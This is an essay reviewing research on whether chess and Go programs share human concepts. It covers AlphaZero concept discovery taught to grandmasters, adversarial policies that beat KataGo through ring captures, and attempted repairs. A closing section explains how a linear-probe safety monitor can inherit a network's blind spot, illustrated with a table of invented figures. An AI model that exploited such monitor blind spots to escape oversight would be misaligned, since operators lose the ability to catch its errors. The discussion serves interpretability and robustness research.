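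In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of good and bad continuations in Leela, and presented one feature for the safety of pieces and another for threats by rooks. Poupart calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they show that such features exist, but not that they are common.

Lin and colleagues list 21 features with rules, out of about 490,000 features in total. They say that the list is not exhaustive and that some features remain hard to interpret. The chess players' ratings in their study are more informative about features in general, but the players judged whether a feature's activations were consistent, and a feature can be consistent without matching a concept that experts use.

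Monroe and colleagues answer the objection better. They annotated the first 20 features from each of the two layers they studied, which is close to a random sample because the order of the features is arbitrary. However, they chose those layers partly because early tests suggested the layers were the easiest to interpret, and the network they sampled imitates people. Nobody has annotated a similar sample from every layer of a superhuman program.

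Even a random sample of features could mislead, because some features affect the network's moves far more than others. A network might have thousands of readable features for where the pieces stand and a few unreadable ones that decide between two good moves. The features also leave out part of what the network computes. In some of Leela's layers, Lin and colleagues' features account for little more than 60% of the variation in the output, and labeling those features does not explain the rest.

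A feature that nobody can name may still correspond to a human concept. The autoencoder may have split a familiar concept badly, or the labeller may be too weak a player to recognise it. Masters also know many patterns that they can't name. A labeller might have no word for a feature that responds to a common arrangement of pawns around a castled king, even though the feature could be close to one of a master's chunks.

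A better test would sample features at random, weighted by their influence on the network's moves. Masters would study some of the positions that activate each feature, then predict which new positions activate it. They wouldn't need to name the feature, so the test would also count patterns they recognise but can't describe. Including features from an untrained network would show how often people find a pattern where the network has learned none.

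## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess students often learn an idea by solving puzzles that share it, even if nobody names it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used this method to look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They extracted concepts from its network without human labels, chose positions that illustrate each one, and gave them to four grandmasters.

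Schut and colleagues picture the problem as two overlapping circles, M for the knowledge encoded in a machine and H for what people know. Probing for a list of human concepts can find only knowledge in the overlap, M∩H. H−M is what only people know. The researchers were looking for concepts in M−H, the knowledge found only in the machine.

However, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version of the study published in 2025, uses "superhuman knowledge" both for knowledge that people lack and for new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have. A discovery in M−H might therefore be a familiar concept that AlphaZero uses in an unfamiliar way.

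### From a line of play to a vector

The method looks for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another:

1. Run AlphaZero's search from a position. Record the line of play it chooses and a clearly worse line that it also explored. If the two lines have similar values and visit counts, discard the pair, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.
2. Add more worse lines that leave the chosen one after its first move, its second move and so on.
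3. Record the network's activations in one layer for every position in these lines.
4. Find the sparsest vector **v** along which each position in the chosen line scores at least as high as the position at the same depth in each worse line.

Step 4 is the problem

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*, *j*) for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*,

where **z**⁺(*t*) holds the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and **z**⁻(*t*, *j*) holds those at the same depth in the worse line that branches off at move *j*. *T* is the length of the lines and *J* is the last branching point. The quantity ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, the same penalty that made McGrath and colleagues' probes sparse. As written, a vector of zeros meets every condition, so a real calculation has to demand some minimum gap between the scores.

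Suppose a layer has three activations and the minimum gap is 1. At one depth, the activations are (3, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 0) in the worse one. At the next depth, they are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). The sparsest solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.5. The second activation also differs at the second depth, but it gets zero weight because the first is enough to separate the lines.

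A plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the chosen line has less of the concept.

To check that these vectors mean something, they tested the ones they had found for human themes from the Strategic Test Suite. When they amplified a theme's vector in AlphaZero's activations, the network played better on puzzles with that theme. This is evidence that the network uses these vectors as well as encoding them. But the vectors may partly track who is winning, so amplifying one might just strengthen a general preference for good continuations. Amplifying the vector for knight outposts on puzzles about open files would help distinguish these explanations.

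### Choosing where to look

Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in the layers where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Two activations that always rise and fall together, for example, add only one to the rank.

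In layer 19, the last before the network splits into its policy and value branches, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In a layer of the policy branch, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the extra variety appeared only after the network had processed them. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, so they searched these two layers. In the search-free network of *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probes also had the most trouble finding human themes in late layers.

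A 5% difference is weak evidence of superhuman concepts. AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may make finer distinctions among the kinds of position in those games, whether or not the distinctions are ideas a person could learn. We also can't tell from a difference in rank what the extra directions represent.

### Two filters

The search produces many candidate vectors, some of which represent well-known concepts, while others fit only the position they came from. The first filter keeps concepts that another network can learn. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected "prototypes", positions in which the vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. As the student network, they picked the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions.

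The student trained on some of the prototypes by reducing

Σ KL(π_teacher(*x*), π_student(*x*)),

the total difference between the two networks' move probabilities. It then took a test on prototypes it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

In the published examples, the student was the version of AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it matched AlphaZero's moves on the test as often as versions that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Control copies of the student that were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

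The students that studied prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes may be unusually instructive in general, so some of the gains may not come from the concept they share. The students were also poor players by Kramnik's account, so an idea could be new to them but familiar to any master.

The second filter is meant to remove ideas that people already have. It compares how well the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games can reproduce a concept's vector:

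novelty(*k*) = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖².

Here **h**₁ to **h**ₖ are *k* basic directions from human games, and **a**₁ to **a**ₖ are *k* basic directions from AlphaZero's games. The weights βᵢ and γᵢ minimize the error of each reconstruction. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error, and a concept passes if its score is positive for every *k* the researchers tried.

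This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 could be taught to a student network, and about 17 of those also counted as novel. As a further safeguard, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since the differences between those versions reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

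The novelty filter is lenient, since a concept passes even if human games describe it almost as well as AlphaZero's do. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives those games an advantage in the comparison. And because the filter compares games rather than knowledge, an idea that masters understand but think is bad will be rare in their games and may look novel. Putting vectors for well-known themes through the same filter would show how many familiar concepts it lets through.

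### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters who took part were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to solve a set of puzzles. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

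| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The 2023 version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The 2025 version lists 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points also fits a total of 16. Either way, this grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

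Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster accounted for nearly half of the gain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing at least eight rises among the ten changes.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, then with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

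The study also had no control for practice. Schut and colleagues do not report a group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or a group who studied its solutions to unrelated positions. The experiments with student networks did include a control trained on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

Without one, the grandmasters' improvement has a simple alternative explanation. After a dozen examples, they knew that the expected answer was often a quiet, strange-looking move, and they could look for one without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players this way, but reply that grandmasters already look for unobvious ideas routinely. In an ordinary position, however, a player doesn't know whether there is one to find.

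The third phase could distinguish the two explanations if it also included puzzles from concepts the grandmaster had not studied. If the grandmaster improved just as much on those, they had learned AlphaZero's general style. The researchers present the study only as a proof of concept. They gave each grandmaster a different set to try as many concepts as possible, so nobody knows whether a second grandmaster would have learned the same ones.

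### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the first-phase puzzles shows how AlphaZero's ideas differ from a grandmaster's. White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

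The difference matters five moves later. Black castles, each side makes a capture on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's knight then moves to g4. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets Black's bishop capture the queen, and then recaptures the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points, but stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king behind it vulnerable. White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

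Chess books cover each part of this plan. Players often provoke a pawn move to weaken a king's shelter, and they sacrifice pieces to attack an exposed king. But a queen sacrifice usually leads to an immediate gain, such as checkmate. Here White instead keeps developing pieces while three points down, relying on a long-term advantage.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White's king is on b1. AlphaZero makes a queen move to prepare the sacrifice of its b-pawn, although advancing the pawn opens lines near its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

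In a position illustrating another concept, Black's king is exposed and White's queen and rooks are ready to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero and human players have different prior beliefs about which concepts matter in a given position. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other than human players do. They also suggest that its aims differ from a person's, because AlphaZero was trained to find the best move, while human players may choose a move that exploits an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

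### New concepts or new weightings

On this reading, AlphaZero mostly has the same concepts as a grandmaster but weighs them differently. How different that is from having new concepts depends on how complicated the weighting is.

Suppose a player scores a position as

*w*₁ × material + *w*₂ × king safety.

A second player who uses the same formula with a smaller *w*₁ has a new weighting but no new concept. A grandmaster could adopt that weighting by remembering to worry less about material.

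In the bishop puzzle, a black pawn on h6 outweighs three points of material, but in most positions it is worth far less. No fixed pair of weights would produce both judgements, so the weights must depend on the position. A player who wants to copy AlphaZero needs to recognise the positions in which a small weakness near the king justifies giving up a queen for two pieces. Sorting positions in this way is itself a concept, so a weighting that varies enough between positions amounts to a new concept, even if it is built entirely from old ones.

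Researchers could measure how far AlphaZero is from a grandmaster in this respect by extending McGrath and colleagues' formula, which gave each human concept a fixed weight, to include combinations of scores, such as material multiplied by king safety. If fixed weights were enough to predict AlphaZero's evaluations, AlphaZero would differ from a grandmaster only in how much weight it gives each concept. Any evaluations that the extended formula still failed to predict might involve a concept that isn't built from human ones.

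*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* takes a small step in this direction with a graph that links the discovered concepts to labelled human ones. The graph links the concept behind the bishop puzzle to White's space and to recaptures. White does gain space in some of the puzzles and recaptures material later in others. The links show which familiar concepts accompany the new one, but not how much of the new concept the familiar ones leave unexplained.

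Even so, the discovered concepts may look more familiar than AlphaZero's concepts in general. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words has to use existing ideas, and a new concept might need a new word. The method can find only concepts that a sparse vector represents, and the first filter keeps only those that a weak network can learn from a small set of examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that people could never grasp, this procedure is unlikely to have found them.

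### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, many more players have learned from programs. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) calls games a rare case in which strategies discovered by machines have shaped human strategies.

The best-known example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals, in 2016. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a person would play it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind explains why the move shocked people. It was a "shoulder hit", a standard way of pressing on an opponent's stone that players learn from an early age to use only on the third or fourth line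 from the edge. AlphaGo used it on the fifth. Go players already had the concept, but AlphaGo changed their view of when it applies, much as AlphaZero's queen sacrifice might do in chess.

Silver adds that professionals now study the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero invented, and that some have become standard in top competitions.

Professional play also improved. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

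Korean players doing military service provided a natural experiment because they had no access to the program. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This comparison makes it likely that the program caused the improvement, but the grandmaster study has no comparison of this kind.

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that Go players also made novel moves more often after AlphaGo, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. They suggest that the programs led players to break with tradition and explore, which may have improved their play.

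The change looks smaller when compared with a longer history. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves. Eight combinations of these moves account for 90% of the games. Beheim measured how much the frequencies of openings changed from one period to the next. This measure rose sharply in 2018 but soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Radically new openings had appeared on a much larger scale in the early twentieth century.

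Beheim also mapped games by their first 50 moves and found that the programs had led to no new families of openings. Since the later programs had taught themselves, Beheim takes this as a sign that people and programs independently converged on the same basic openings.

The two studies are compatible because new variations can appear within old families of openings. Beheim notes that Go students often hear of a program finding a better alternative to the usual reply at some point in a sequence. Comparing only the first two moves would miss most of these changes. Players who agree on an opening may also have different reasons for choosing the same moves.

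### Learning ideas or learning moves

Go players may have improved by absorbing the programs' ideas or by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that players may copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Memorising moves would be enough to produce this pattern. Experts seem able to memorise that much, since Chassy and Gobet estimate that a chess master knows about 100,000 opening moves.

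The rise in novel moves doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a move can be new to the record of human games and still come from a program the player consulted beforehand. The gains among younger players fit both explanations, because these players may pick up ideas faster or spend more time memorising variations.

The grandmaster study is more informative on this point because the final puzzles were new to the players, so they could not have solved them with memorised moves. Go researchers could run a similar test on existing games by comparing the Korean players who had access to the program with those who did not, using only moves made after a game had left every sequence that programs commonly recommend. If the players with access still played better, they had learned more than specific moves to play.

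## Unusual positions that defeat superhuman Go programs

A Go player who understands what makes a group alive can apply the idea to unfamiliar shapes, and a program with the same concept should be able to do so too. Studies of activations mostly use ordinary positions, where a human concept and a rough substitute for it usually agree. Positions that a strong program gets badly wrong can show where its working concept differs from the human one, but they don't show what it uses instead. Some blunders have other causes, such as a search that stops too early, so the most informative failures are those where the program's own evaluation is confident and wrong.

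### An opponent trained against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found failures of this kind in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned by AlphaZero's method, except that it played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Its search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves against an early version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it started to win.

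The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. KataGo trained under rules that count every stone left on the board, even one that human players would agree is dead. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game in the adversary's favour. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass early, then trained another adversary.

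The new adversary first built a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary encircled the ring from outside and captured it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

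More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's search simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that at 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 simulations per move and generally played poorly. It lost to one of the paper's authors, a Go novice, and ranked at beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

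Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network's policy and value. It may therefore not detect the danger until it has looked ahead as far as the capture. The researchers picked ten positions in which KataGo had one last chance to save the game. With 1,600 simulations it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. In five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

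### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

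The weakness is therefore more general than a particular sequence of moves, and people can describe it in words. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tells players to trap the program's attacking stones and start taking away their liberties, even if the race looks lost. The program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

Other programs have the same weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, when it was running 100,000 simulations per move. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. Different teams trained these programs, so the cause is probably something the programs share, such as their network design or self-play training.

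### KataGo's activations on rings

To see how KataGo processes rings, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that one had a complete ring and the other had a ring with a gap. They chose changes that kept the same groups alive, the best move the same and the score almost identical. A human player would judge the two positions alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

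In layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels (grids with one activation per board point) changed across the whole board when the researchers broke the ring. These channels did not stand out when the ring already had a gap and the researchers moved a stone without closing it. They also differed between this version of KataGo and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

These channels evidently respond to rings, but they may not cause the misjudgement. The two versions of KataGo already differed clearly by about layer 21, so the researchers suspect that the error starts before layer 26. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change. Copying the channels from a position with a broken ring into one with a complete ring would test whether they contribute to the misjudgement.

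### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu's proposed explanation is that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone in both directions. Like AlphaZero's, these networks are convolutional, so each layer combines information only from nearby points. In this account, the network adds each stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result to the next stone. At any stone, it estimates the whole group's liberties by adding that stone's own to the totals arriving from both sides.

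This works for a line of stones or a group that branches like a tree, because the totals stop growing once they include everything up to the ends. It can fail for a ring, which has no ends, because the totals can keep growing.

Suppose 16 black stones form the border of a five-by-five square. White occupies every point next to them except one above the middle of the top side and one below the middle of the bottom side, so the ring has two liberties. The stone in the middle of the right side is four stones away from each of the stones that touch a liberty. If totals move one stone per step, its count is correctly two after four steps. After 12 steps, totals from both liberties also reach it the long way round, and the network counts the same liberties again. After 20 steps, the first totals have gone all the way round the ring and reach it a second time.

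Replacing the black stone in the top left corner with a white one turns the ring into a line with the same two liberties, and the count stays correct:

| Steps | Count in the ring | Count in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 28 | 8 | 2 |

Two white moves could capture the ring, but a group with eight liberties would usually be in no hurry to defend itself.

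This is a hypothesis, and Wu puts the chance that it is broadly right at more than 70%. A real network would not follow the procedure literally, since each of its layers learns a separate computation. Wu expects networks to handle the smallest rings correctly, such as the stones around a single eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape. Large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that would avoid counting the same liberty twice.

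In support of this explanation, Wu reports that KataGo's misjudgement disappears in many positions when an edit breaks the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. But nobody has found the running totals in KataGo's activations. KataGo also receives liberty counts in its input, so it should not need to count liberties itself. The error may instead be in its count of the moves that the opponent would realistically need to capture the group, or in its count of the group's eyes. Counting one eye twice would be especially misleading, because two eyes normally make a group safe.

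### How Leela Zero reads ladders

There is better evidence that a Go network can use local rules to determine something about distant parts of the board. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied how Leela Zero's network evaluates ladders. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening capture with every move. The chase fails if it runs into one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker. KataGo's designers wrote code that gives its network information about ladders, but Leela Zero's network has to compute this from the positions of the stones.

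Du created 50 pairs of positions, one with a ladder breaker and one without. Without search, Leela Zero typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. Du then copied activations from the positions with breakers into those without. Copying one channel in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the difference in the move's log probability. The next most influential channel produced 15.7%.

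Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, and the network judges the ladder almost as soon as information about the breaker can arrive. Du concludes that the network uses simple rules of thumb and does not play out the ladder internally. Some channels looked as if they were playing it out, which could easily have misled a researcher who examined only the activations, but those channels had no causal role.

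The influential channel doesn't represent the whole concept of a ladder. When Du removed the ladder by moving a stone, the channel barely changed, although the network's choice of move changed completely. Ladders can run in four directions, and each seems to have its own channel, whereas a person who has learned to read ladders in one direction can read them in the others.

These results make Wu's hypothesis more plausible because they show that self-play can produce narrow local rules for a problem people solve with one general idea, but they don't establish that Leela Zero or KataGo counts liberties the way Wu suggests.

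### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 simulations per move. The adversary still captured rings, but it built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

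Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. One was Wu's continuing practice of adding ring positions to KataGo's training. Another was to alternate between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. After each repair, they trained new adversaries, which found new ring attacks:

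| Program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. One adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 simulations but 4% at 4,096.

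The transformer is the best test of Wu's hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues trained it by self-play and estimate that it matches top human players with 32,768 simulations. It is still vulnerable, so the limits of convolutional networks cannot be the whole explanation. The other part of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in self-play, applies equally to transformers. A transformer could also learn to pass totals between neighbours, though its design doesn't force it to.

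Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from capturing one back. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu reports that the network's predictions for these positions are the same under different versions of the repetition rule. The network receives the rule as an input but does not use it here, perhaps because the rule hardly ever matters for this shape in normal games.

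KataGo switched to a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results for ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to such attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to think that KataGo has overcome the weakness.

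### A missing concept or a faulty one?

KataGo might lack the human concept of a living group, or it might have the concept with a fault that more training could repair.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. The programs' losses to ring attacks don't establish this. Some of KataGo's channels respond strongly to whether a ring is complete, so its activations contain information about rings, but KataGo fails to use that information to judge correctly whether the ring is safe.

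There is also good evidence that KataGo has something close to the human concept. It could hardly play at a superhuman level if it misjudged which groups are alive in ordinary games, and changing one stone sometimes corrects its evaluation of a ring. This would make sense if KataGo had the right concept but relied on an incorrect count.

However, the nine-round experiment suggests that there is more than one fault, because training on some rings did not fix the problem for others. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary but remained vulnerable to the next, which changed details such as the ring's size or the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to people and do not make the attacks much harder to defend against.

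Wu partly defends KataGo in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in size, liberties and eyes, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. These details combine in a huge number of ways. Even ordinary capturing races can be difficult for professionals who have studied them all their lives. KataGo meets enough ordinary races in self-play to learn them well, but too little of what it learns carries over to rings.

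KataGo seems to have a collection of rules that match the human concept in nearly every position self-play produces, rather than a general rule that covers all shapes. This is a problem for the version of the natural abstraction hypothesis in which two minds that share a concept share exactly the same one. When people see an unfamiliar ring of stones, they can fall back on the rules of the game by tracing the stones, counting each liberty once and working out who will win the capturing race. KataGo's search can do something similar, but often only when the capture is close.

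A more direct test would train KataGo on many kinds of ring while holding back one kind, such as rings with a living group inside. If it then judged the held-back kind correctly, it would probably have learned a general rule. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries changed several details at once, so their results don't show which changes cause the failures.

### Human blind spots

Human experts also fail in systematic ways. In the Einstellung experiments, chess masters missed a checkmate that they could find once a bishop had moved. Similarly, KataGo can misjudge a ring of stones until one stone changes. It would therefore be unfair to judge a program by its worst positions but people by their usual play.

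Nobody has searched for human weaknesses as thoroughly as researchers searched for KataGo's. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and KataGo could not learn from its defeats during this training. Researchers cannot play millions of games against a human professional who never adapts. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had exploited the weakness.

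The adversary that beats KataGo plays like a beginner, but another participant in the discussion with Wu guesses that a similar search against Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, would find flaws that only another top grandmaster could exploit. The Einstellung results are consistent with this guess, since even the masters misled by the familiar checkmate did about as well as strong club players.

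People also seem to recover from this mistake more easily than KataGo does. Tseng and colleagues point out that the defense against ring attacks is easy to explain to novices, who can apply it to rings of different shapes and sizes. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for almost a year and a half, but it still lost more than half its games against a new version of the attack.

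## What differing concepts mean for interpretability

Anyone watching the board can see when KataGo has lost a ring of stones. Other AI systems can make mistakes that are harder to spot or more serious, and interpretability researchers hope to learn from such a system's activations what it is doing and why. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero partly to find out what interpretability can achieve. They argued that if strong networks' concepts resembled nothing human, people would struggle to understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions.

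### From shared concepts to faithful explanations

The argument has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the network's output, not a plausible story about it.
2. That computation works with the network's own concepts.
3. People can follow an explanation only if they understand the concepts in it.

If all three are true and a network's concepts are foreign to people, any explanation people can follow will misdescribe what the network did.

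The first premise sets a high standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. In ordinary pawn races, the shortcut with the imaginary square gives the same answers as a program that plays out every move but reaches them differently, so it is only behaviourally faithful to the program. In Réti's position, the shortcut gives the wrong answer. People who want to predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations need explanatory faithfulness.

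Whether the second premise holds depends on the level of description. People understand each step in AlphaZero's network, because it is simple arithmetic, but a list of millions of multiplications would not explain how the system plays. A useful explanation has to leave out detail, and how much it can leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a system, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs a precise one.

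The third premise is true, but people can learn new concepts, as the grandmaster study tried to show with concepts from AlphaZero. The argument therefore shows only that people must be able to learn a network's concepts, not that they must already have them.

Sharing concepts isn't enough for a good explanation either, because a network may relate them differently than people do. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, which people had arranged into broader groups, such as flowers for roses, tulips, poppies, orchids and sunflowers. The researchers added up the probabilities the network gave to the members of each group. If the network splits its probability between rose and tulip, nearly all of it falls on flowers, and the confusion fits the human grouping. Most of the network's mistakes did not fit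 the human groups. It had learned to tell images apart by visual properties such as colour, while the human groups reflect biology and use. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it gives indirect evidence about its internal organisation. Still, someone who knew only that the network could recognise roses would probably guess wrong about what it confuses them with.

### Three kinds of concept

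When people and a network share a concept, researchers can name it and use the name in explanations. They still have to check that the network's version matches the human one in unusual cases.

Unfamiliar concepts take time to teach, even when people can learn them. A person can't study a new concept for weeks before approving each of a system's decisions. But a few people could learn it once, label examples and use them to build an automatic monitor.

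When people cannot learn a concept at all, they can only check its effects. Researchers can record which situations activate it, remove it from the activations and see how the system's behaviour changes. If the effects are bad, they can restrict the system. But their results cover only the situations they tested, and without understanding the concept they have little basis for choosing which situations to test next.

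In practice, it will be hard to tell a concept that people can't learn from one that nobody has explained well. A system's concept can also match a human one in nearly all situations but differ in a few, which is a particular problem for anyone who relies on the concept's name.

### A monitor that repeats the network's mistake

Suppose a Go program's operators want a warning before it neglects a group of stones in danger. They train a linear probe to predict "this group is alive" from the network's activations, using groups that Go players have labelled. In ordinary positions the network's concept agrees with the players', so the probe can succeed by reading the network's concept. With large rings of stones, which have caused errors in several superhuman programs, the network represents a dying group as safe, and the probe then outputs that the group is alive.

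These invented figures show how the probe might perform on 100,000 groups from ordinary games:

| Type of group | Groups | Probe correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 98,901 | 99% |
| Large ring in danger | 100 | 10 | 10% |
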